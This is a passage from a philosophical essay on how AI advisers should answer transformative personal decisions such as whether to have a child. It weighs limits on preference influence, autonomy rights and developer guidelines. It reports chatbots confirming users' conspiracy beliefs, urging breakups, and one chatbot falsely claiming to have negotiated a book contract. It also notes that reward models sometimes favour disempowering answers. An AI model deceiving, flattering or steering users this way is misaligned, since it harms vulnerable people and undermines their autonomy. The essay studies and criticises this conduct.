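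Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this limit alone, so we need to see whether the others exclude the encouragement.

#### Bounded influence

The limit aimed most directly at the problem compares the person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the preferences we would expect with the system and those we would expect under the baseline. Over time, these distances must add up to no more than a budget, B, and none may exceed a maximum, δ_max. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do.

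Suppose a lawyer would have gone on valuing nursing at 5, and encouragement raises this by 0.2 a month. After a year, he values it at 7.4, a gap of 2.4. If the maximum gap is 1, the system has to stop encouraging him after five months. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition applies it to the whole gap at each moment. This makes it useful protection against months of gentle encouragement, because a system can't get round it by changing him slowly.

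It is hard to set one maximum for everyone, because life-changing choices themselves change people's preferences. Becoming a mother would raise the woman's rating of parenthood by five points. If one honest answer leads her to have a child she wouldn't otherwise have had, the formula counts all five points as a departure from the baseline. A maximum of 1 would rule out that answer, even though the system did nothing to encourage her afterwards. A maximum of 5 would allow it. But retraining by itself raises the lawyer's rating of nursing by only one point, from 7 to 8, so a maximum of 5 would also allow the system to raise his rating well beyond that by talking him into loving his new job.

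Kanwal and Tran could reply that they object only to large or rapid changes driven mainly by the system, and that the child, not the system, changed the woman. That distinction is sensible, but their formula only compares where people end up with and without the system, so it doesn't separate the effects of what the system says from the effects of acting on it.

The formula also compares averages. If the system's messages were equally likely to make a lawyer two points keener on nursing or two points less keen, the average change would be zero, and the formula would show no influence. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would fix this.

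#### Factual error

Another limit, *epistemic integrity*, applies to the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. If ℰ(b) is the error in such a belief, measured against the evidence, then the system must not be expected to increase it:

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ)

This would stop the system telling the lawyer that nurses rarely work nights. It should also stop a subtler trick, sending him a true story every week about someone who left the law and loved nursing, because the stories increase his error if they lead him to think that nearly everyone who retrains is happy. It would also distinguish Bob from Diana, because the conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and the nudge gives Diana none.

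But the limit covers only factual error, and much encouragement, such as "You're doing something worthwhile," makes no factual claim. Telling a tired student that his old colleagues have shallow lives is closer to a value judgment than to a factual error. Most of the 15 lawyers could have come to approve this way without acquiring any false beliefs about nursing.

The remaining two limits don't help much with this. *Inner coherence* restricts conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as her immediate wants and her long-term values. The lawyer has less inner conflict once he stops doubting, so encouraging him successfully may even improve his score. *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep a person's options open when it isn't sure what she wants. This helps the lawyer, who can try weekend work first, but the woman can't keep both of her options open forever.

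Together, the limits narrow the gap by excluding lies and, if the numbers are tight enough, prolonged pressure. They still allow a modest amount of honest-sounding encouragement, which may be enough to sway someone who was nearly undecided. Unlike a process test, none of them checks whether the person would still approve if she knew how the system had won her approval. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave others to choose the tolerances, the distance measure and the baseline. As with Pettigrew's weights, much of the answer depends on those choices.

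#### When the baseline is already bad

Measuring influence against no intervention assumes that the person would be all right if the system left her alone. Kanwal and Tran admit that this assumption fails where her existing preferences encode harm, as with discrimination, addiction and violence. They say that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for preventing manipulation, but that in such cases intervention may be needed to preserve someone's agency.

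The Joan who has no money of her own believes that wives shouldn't have any, and she will go on believing it if the system leaves her alone. Suppose a few conversations about her options would lead her to want her own bank account. The formula would count this as influence, just as it would if the system talked a financially independent woman into giving up her account. A tight limit would protect both women from the system's influence, but it would also preserve the effects of what Joan's husband's family did to her.

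We could use a different baseline for Joan, such as how her preferences would have developed if nobody had punished her for disagreeing. But the system could only guess at that, as a human adviser would. Kanwal and Tran accept that once a model includes changes in preference, we need further value judgments to decide which changes are improvements. Difficulties like these are one reason some researchers want to stop treating satisfying preferences as the goal of AI design.

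### What happens in real conversations

These models show what a system would have a reason to do if developers trained it in certain ways, but not how often conversations with AI systems change what people value. Kanwal and Tran cite two experiments on Facebook. In one, changing what 689,003 users saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These are good evidence that a platform can affect its users, but neither involved an AI adviser, and emotions and political opinions may be easier to shift than someone's view of parenthood.

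The most relevant evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations and rate them for three kinds of harm: false beliefs about reality, value judgments that weren't really the user's own, and actions that didn't fit the user's values. The team distinguished conversations that only had the potential for such harm from those in which it seemed to have happened.

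| Kind of harm | Share of conversations showing signs that it had happened | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against one's own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Adopting distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Making value judgments that weren't one's own | None detected | – |

The cases in the first row typically involved people who had sent a message that Claude had written or helped them write, often to a partner, a former partner or a relative. They later said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people don't endorse the help they received. But most of them regretted a message rather than a decision about how to live, and people also regret messages they write themselves. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the regret was due to the AI.

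The people who adopted distorted beliefs are more worrying for an endorsement standard. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them after Claude confirmed their suspicions. They ended relationships, confronted the supposed conspirators or filed documents, and some lost money or became isolated. Most of them said they still believed this rather than expressing regret, and some thanked Claude. If we had judged the answers by asking these users, we would have rejected the messages they regretted but approved many of the answers that confirmed delusions.

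The absence of detected cases in the last row is not reassuring, because the method finds this kind of harm only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really changed would see nothing to complain about, so the study would miss the cases where the influence was most successful. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point and consider all their figures probable underestimates.

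The overall rates also include many conversations about other topics, such as software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use and rarely raised these problems. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where the woman's question would probably belong, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. Finding potential for harm is much weaker than finding harm, though, because a conversation could qualify if the user regularly asked Claude to decide what was right, even if its answers matched what she already thought. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

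In the conversations where Claude might have replaced a user's values with its own, nearly all the users had asked for its verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?". Claude told some of them that a partner was toxic or that they must leave. Few pushed back, and some ended relationships on that basis. The invented case of the lawyers therefore looks slightly misleading, because the encouragement there came from the system. In practice, a person may ask for reassurance every evening, and a system that gives it will seem helpful to her.

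Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They then tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. Although it was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. So the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe in theory seems to be present in ordinary approval ratings, at least for some conversations. But users give a thumbs-up within minutes, so it doesn't show how they would have judged the same conversation a year later.

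An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could give the same answer to people facing a similar decision, randomly choose half to receive months of encouragement, and record what everyone values before and after. They could also stop the encouragement three months before asking for the final verdict. If endorsement then fell from 95 in 100 to about 70, the system would only have been sustaining it. If it stayed at 95, the lawyers might have learned to love nursing or been thoroughly persuaded, and the researchers would have to ask them why.

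## What should an AI answer to such a question claim?

When the 32-year-old woman asks whether to have a child, the system has to say something, even if its developer makes sure that it never encourages anyone after answering. Even a single answer can favour one of her selves over the others.

### Six rules for answering

We can use the figures from the self-confirming version of her choice to compare the rules a system could follow. At 32 she prefers not having a child, by 6 to 4. At 40 she would prefer whichever life she had, rating it 9 if she had a child and 7 if she didn't. Suppose for simplicity that the system knows all this and that the ratings share one scale. Suppose also that better information alone would raise her present rating of having a child only from 4 to 5.

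| Rule | Answer to the woman | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her present values | "Don't have a child, because you prefer your life without one." | Repeats the view she came with, including any mistakes behind it |
| Follow her present values, better informed | "Don't have a child, because you would still prefer not to if you knew more." | Some of the information may come only with new values |
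| Follow the later self she can expect to become | "Do either, because you will be glad of whichever you choose." | Doesn't choose between two later selves who disagree |
| Follow a weighted mix, with 0.6 on the later self | "Have a child, because that life scores higher on average across your present and later values." | A weight of 0.4 reverses the answer |
| Say only what every relevant self would accept | "Decide on purpose, rather than waiting until you no longer can." | Leaves out the question she asked |
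| Give no verdict and describe each path | "Here is how each life would probably go, and how people living it tend to judge it." | Leaves the decision to her, and the choice of details can still steer her |

Without their reasons, several of these answers would sound the same. If the system only told her not to have a child, she couldn't tell whether it had corrected her mistakes or just repeated her own view. If the developer then switched from the second rule to the fourth, the system would start telling her to have one, though nothing about her had changed.

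A system that gives a verdict should say whose standard it used. "Judged by what you want now, not having a child is slightly better" is a narrower claim than "You shouldn't have a child". The person asking can check the narrower claim against her own view of what she wants, and it leaves open whether her present wants should decide the matter.

### What she would want if she knew more

The second rule looks like the safest way to reach a verdict, because the system would correct her mistakes without replacing her values. Researchers have built systems that help people work out what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated farmer picking apples was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. A chatbot guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others, and asked why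 they did or didn't matter. Another nine people did the same for a self-driving car in moral dilemmas. Each participant then judged 50 new scenarios. Across the two studies, models that used the chatbot conversations predicted these judgments 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than similar models that didn't.

However, participants made the 50 judgments after the conversation, so the chatbot may have helped form the views that the models then predicted. This hardly matters with apples, but if a system asks the woman, "Who will visit you when you are 80?", the question may point out something she had overlooked or give her a new fear. Either way, she might report afterwards that she understands her wishes better.

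A more general difficulty with appealing to an idealised version of someone is that what they want may depend on the order in which they learn things. Suppose 500 people have written honestly about life with or without children, and the woman ends up wanting a child if she reads the parents' accounts first, but not wanting one if she reads the other accounts first. She reads the same true accounts either way, so "what she would want with full information" has no single answer. She could choose the order herself, but she may have no view about it. We could ask which order her informed self would recommend, but she has two possible informed selves, and each may recommend the order that produced her.

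Information can still help her. If she thinks childcare costs twice what it does, the system can correct her and explain what the real cost implies, given her present values. That is a specific mistake, and she would probably agree it was one whichever life she went on to lead. The system claims much more when it says it knows what she would want after all possible reflection. If different ways of reflecting lead to different wants, she has to decide which one to trust, and a system that reports a single result hides that decision from her.

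### Predictions and recommendations

A system could avoid verdicts by telling her only that most people in her position later say they are glad they had a child. That prediction may be true. But suppose that 92 per cent of parents who once leaned against having children, as she does, say at 40 that they are glad they had them, and that 90 per cent of women who started out like her and stayed childless are glad they did. If the first figure showed that she should have a child, the second would show that she shouldn't.

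If only 70 per cent of the childless women were glad, the comparison would favour having a child. To turn it into a recommendation, the system would still need to assume all of the following:

- She will respond as these people did.
- They say what they really think.
- Their gladness shows that the life is good for them, and doesn't just come from love for a particular child or from making the best of things.
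- She should be guided now by standards she would acquire later.

Better surveys would help with the first two assumptions and might help with the third. They can't establish the last, because it isn't a claim about how anyone will feel.

These assumptions are easy to accept for many ordinary decisions. If 92 per cent of patients with a bad knee are glad they had an operation, and few who refused it are glad they did, that is a good reason to have it. The patient wants to walk without pain now and will want the same next year. So people are used to treating such figures as advice, and they are usually right to. This makes the figure about parents misleading when the system gives it alone, because the woman asked whether she *should* have a child and will hear it as a yes. She is less likely to do so if the system also gives the figure for childless women.

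Developers also have to test predictions and recommendations differently. If the system tells 100 women that they have a 92 per cent chance of being glad they had children, and 92 of them are, its prediction was accurate, even if all 100 would have had better lives without children. A developer could therefore keep improving the system's forecasts without learning whether it should recommend parenthood.

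#### The illusion of opting

Ji (2026) argues in a May preprint, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that AI systems make this mistake easier. Ji starts from Ullmann-Margalit's idea of opting, which means knowingly making a transformative and irrevocable choice. In Ji's "illusion of opting", a person seems to face such a choice, but the system has already made one future look reasonable and within reach. She then moves towards it without having properly understood or questioned it.

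Ji's first example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a book contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent, but the meeting never happened. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. In the second example, which involves no false statement, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree used to lead to.

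The student's case supports Ji's argument better than the guard's does, because more accurate answers would have been enough to protect the guard. Ji mainly worries that AI can present radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty. Whether the woman would conceive within a year is an ordinary uncertainty, which a probability describes well. What being a mother would come to mean to her is radically uncertain, because the experience may change her standards. A score for "fit with parenthood" would make this uncertainty look ordinary.

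Ji proposes a standard of *existential honesty*, which would require a system to say what it can't know, which values it presupposes, and which alternatives its answer makes less visible. Adding a margin of error wouldn't be enough. A system that reports that 92 per cent of parents are glad, give or take three points, is honest about sampling error but still hasn't said why their gladness should guide her.

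The paper has two other requirements. *Ecological rationality* means fitting the guidance to the person's circumstances. A woman with a doctor, a sister and several frank friends can treat the system's answer as one opinion among many, whereas an isolated person may have nothing to compare it with. *Counterfactual reparation* means preserving or repairing the alternatives that a recommendation helps to close off. Repair is possible for the lawyer, who might get help returning to the law. Nobody can restore the woman's childless life once she has a child, so the system has to keep that alternative under consideration before she decides.

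Ji also wants systems to keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations. These records would help people judge advice separately from its results. At 40, the woman could see what the system had assumed about her and decide whether it had advised her fairly, even if she wouldn't change anything that happened.

Ji's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't show how common the illusion is. It may also overstate the danger of figures. It is important for a woman to know that many parents with her history of depression had a very hard first year, even if she can't know from the figure what her own year would mean to her. Ji accepts that such estimates are useful for ordinary decisions. They can be useful for transformative ones too, as long as the system doesn't present them as the whole answer.

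### Does anyone have the right to persuade her?

Even if the system had good reasons to prefer one life for her, it might be wrong to press them on her. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when we may interfere to stop someone from making a transformative choice. In one example, Adam is considering becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie wonders whether to try to stop him. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation.

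Akhlaghi rejects the view that Charlie may interfere if doing so is in Adam's interests, for two reasons. First, Charlie can't know what parenthood would be like for Adam, even if Charlie is a father himself, because the brothers have different histories and characters. Second, if Adam's interests would change, it seems arbitrary to choose either his present interests or his future ones as the standard. The same two problems arise if Charlie tries to calculate expected utilities.

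Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to *revelatory autonomy*, which means deciding for themselves whether to discover who they will become by making a transformative choice. This right belongs to the Adam who faces the choice, so Charlie doesn't have to work out which Adam's interests count. The right protects what Akhlaghi calls self-making. We can see ourselves as partly our own work because we chose some of the experiences that formed us.

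Other moral considerations can outweigh the right, so you may stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to find out who he would become. The right is also stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values. Interfering with someone's choice to go to university would need much more justification than interfering with her choice to eat her first cheeseburger.

According to Akhlaghi, even a good argument can violate someone's autonomy. It can respect her ability to reason while leaving her too little room to make the decision herself, for example if it comes too early or too forcefully. An adviser also disrespects her if he argues as though he knew better than she does what the experience would be like for her, as in "You would love being a mother." Users might accept this claim more readily from a system that has read a million parents' accounts than from a brother,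 even though those accounts all come from other people.

But unlike Adam, the woman asked for help, and Akhlaghi notes in the paper that such a request can matter. In an article from the University of Cambridge, he adds that it can be justifiable to give people factual information they ask for and don't have. So on his view, the system can tell her what surveys of parents have found, but it has more reason to hesitate before arguing for one of the two lives.

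Akhlaghi discusses only attempts to prevent a transformative choice. If the system urged the woman to have a child, it would be pressing her to make such a choice. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a matching right not to undergo transformative experiences. In one of Silver's examples, Samuel is 17 and has enough credits to start university early, but could stay for his last year of school. Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to go early, even if he would end up happier. On Silver's view, people have made themselves who they are through past decisions and are entitled to affirm the result. If both rights exist, an adviser needs a special justification for pushing the woman in either direction.

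Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, deny that Akhlaghi has discovered a new right. They argue that his account does no better than its rivals at avoiding claims nobody can know. One of his own examples suggests why. He says we may stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of his body because we have strong reasons to protect him from gratuitous harm. But we can't call the harm gratuitous without some idea of how bad the result would be for him, and Akhlaghi thinks we often lack that idea when a choice is transformative.

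They also argue that the right covers both too much and too little, because it can't hold for many transformative choices, and the reasons for it apply equally to many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. Joining a gang of burglars might transform a young man, but it is hard to believe that he has even a weak right to find out how. And if the woman should be free to decide about a child without pressure, she should surely be free to decide which of two similar flats to rent, although neither will change her values.

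These objections seem fair, but Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald accept what they call Akhlaghi's core insight, that interfering in transformative choices, including by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than people assume. So a developer can make a system slower to argue for one life over another without first settling whether the right exists. The system still shouldn't withhold facts. If the woman decides against having a child because she wrongly believes her illness is hereditary, not correcting her would hardly give her more control over who she becomes.

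### Judging the adviser instead of the choice

All the rules so far that give a verdict aim to satisfy somebody's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake for AI systems that help people over long periods. Satisfying preferences works well enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, because people usually know how to trade quality against cost. It also works when people's preferences change because they learn, provided the system aims at what they would want if they knew more.

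The standard of later endorsement breaks down when a person's values really change, because her new preferences needn't be more informed or rational than her old ones. If the AI serves her current preferences, it may end up shifting them in ways nobody wants. If it averages her preferences over her life, it has to decide how much weight to give each one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats her as a series of moments and ignores what unifies her as a person.

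They propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose system is that of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone values, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. It recognises that some options are hard to compare, doesn't pretend to know which is better, and helps her make an informed choice. It allows her values to change in acceptable ways without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account.

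They also argue that training already works partly like this. Developers who pay people to compare a chatbot's answers usually ask them which is more helpful, harmless or truthful. The raters' choices are therefore evidence about a standard, rather than about what the raters want for themselves.

This approach helps with the woman's question because we can judge the answer by whether the system got the facts right, described both lives fairly and avoided pressure, all of which is settled when it answers. The mother of 40 and the childless woman of 40 could agree that the system had advised her well while disagreeing about whether to have a child. Similarly, two patients who chose different treatments can agree that their doctor explained the options properly.

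It still requires values, because somebody has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate this. In a community where everyone expects a good adviser to tell young couples to have children, the agreed standard would favour the life with children. Their proposal also relies on telling acceptable changes of value from unacceptable ones, which they admit is difficult. And a good assistant shouldn't treat every choice as hard. If Harman's 14-year-old girl asks whether to conceive a child, a neutral answer would be bad advice.

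#### What developers say they want

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its chatbot, Claude, and plays a part in training it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and to help them in a way that reflects care for their "deep interests and intentions".

The first phrase suggests the woman's present self, since she is the adult in the conversation. The second is less clear. Her intentions are the ones she has now, but her deep interests could be what she would want if she were better informed, or what would be good for her whatever she wants. In that last sense, they could include the interests of the mother she might become. A system guided by the first phrase would leave the decision to her, while one that emphasised deep interests might treat them as grounds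 for arguing for a particular choice.

OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares OpenAI's models to an honest human assistant and says they should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". "Their own" again refers to the person asking. But "best" needs a standard, and the woman's best decision by her present values may not be the best by her later ones.

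For most requests, such as help with a tax form, all these readings lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers only when acting on the answer would change what the user values. If a developer wanted its system to give answers that users "would endorse on reflection", it would have to say when the reflection takes place. The standard is informed endorsement if users reflect before the choice, and later endorsement if they reflect ten years afterwards. Later endorsement brings all the difficulties that arise when an answer helps shape the values by which the user judges it.

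### What a conditional answer contains

An AI that follows the last rule in the table, describing each path, can give a useful answer or a vague one. A useful answer states what is likely to happen if she has a child and if she doesn't, and how sure anyone can be about each outcome.

The answer should begin with how she is likely to change, including changes in what she cares about. It should tell her that she will have less free time if she has a child, and also that free time may matter less to her, which is a change in her values. It should also cover life without a child, because a woman who stays childless will change between 32 and 40 too, though perhaps less predictably.

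The system should then say how people who took each path now feel about their choice. Ideally it would compare answers to the same question from people who began with her doubts. The polls of parents don't allow this comparison, and the system should say so. It should also report why people are glad or sorry, since some of their reasons may not apply to her.

The remaining part, and probably the most useful, is to separate the considerations that would survive the change from those that wouldn't. A consideration survives if it would still count in the same direction for both of her later selves, even if they gave it different weights. Suppose she has told the system about four concerns:

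| Her concern at 32 | Would it still count for both later selves? |
|---|---|
| She has had depression, and it could return after a birth | Yes |
| Her partner may leave most of the childcare to her | Yes |
| She has little saved | Yes, though it may worry a mother more |
| She would lose her weekends for painting | Perhaps not, because a mother might mind much less |

Suppose she prefers not having a child by two points, with 1.5 coming from the worry about her partner and 0.5 from the painting. All her selves have a reason to want the worry about her partner settled. If he arranges six months of leave and she trusts him to take it, her rating of having a child rises from 4 to 5.5, against 6 for not having one. The system can then tell her that the remaining half point comes from the painting, which she might care about less as a mother. She can decide whether to discount it for that reason.

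She shouldn't decide on the surviving considerations alone. Love for a child would matter enormously to the mother, and painting might matter just as much to the childless woman, but the list may exclude both because the two later selves would value them so differently. A decision based only on health, money and her partner's reliability would leave out much of what makes either life worth choosing. The list is more useful as a guide to what she should settle first.

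Put together, the answer might read:

> "If you have a child, you will probably come to care about that child more than almost anything you care about now, and your free weekends may matter less to you. If you don't, painting is more likely to remain as much a part of your life as it is now. Most parents say they would have children again, but I don't know how many of them started with your doubts, and I don't have a comparable figure for people who decided against it. Your doctor can tell you more about the risk of depression. Your biggest worry seems to be whether your partner would do his share. That would matter whether or not your priorities changed, so I would talk to him first. Going by what you want now, not having a child is the slightly better choice, though you would probably disagree if you became a mother."

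The last two sentences are both needed. If the system left out the first, it would be withholding something it could reasonably tell her, and without the second, the answer would give her present self more authority than the system can justify.

Descriptions can still steer people, for example if the system describes a newborn in one paragraph and an empty house in the next. Developers could test for this by giving undecided people the same facts in different orders and checking whether their leanings differ afterwards. If they do, no order is neutral, but the system could vary the order between users so that it doesn't push everyone the same way.

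### Does declining a verdict abandon her?

Someone who asks whether to have a child may already have spent a year listing considerations. If the AI gives her another list, she could reasonably feel that it has refused to help. A close friend would tell her what he thought. Anthropic warns against helping in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", and an answer that only says the decision is personal would fit that description.

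The complaint is fair when the system has grounds for a verdict but doesn't share them. If her partner is violent, or pregnancy would put her life at serious risk, considerations that all her selves share are enough to advise against having a child in her present circumstances, and the system should say so plainly. It should also tell her if she is about to lose an option by waiting, since it can warn her against drifting into one life without favoring either.

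When the remaining considerations don't settle the matter, a verdict might relieve her, but the conditional answer gives her something to act on. In the example, she learns from it which conversation to have first and how much of her reluctance depends on that conversation.

A woman deciding whether to have children knows that her friend adores his own and can discount his enthusiasm. She can also ask another friend who will say the opposite. An AI system that is slightly biased towards parenthood will have the same bias with everyone who asks, and most of them won't know about it. If a million people asked and the bias changed the decisions of only two in a hundred, 20,000 people would choose differently.

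She may still insist on asking what the system would do in her place. It can't answer that honestly if it isn't the kind of thing that could have a child. But it can answer a related question, such as which choice fits better with what she has told it, or which she would favour if she gave the mother's values equal weight. If she picks the question, she also decides the standard for judging the choice. Answering the question she picks respects her request better than refusing, and Akhlaghi would presumably find it easier to justify than persuasion she didn't ask for.

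One drawback is that some people will remember only the verdict. A tired person who reads that not having a child is "slightly ahead" may treat the matter as settled. The system could ask her to say in her own words what the verdict depends on before she relies on it. If she says that the system told her not to have a child, it should explain again.
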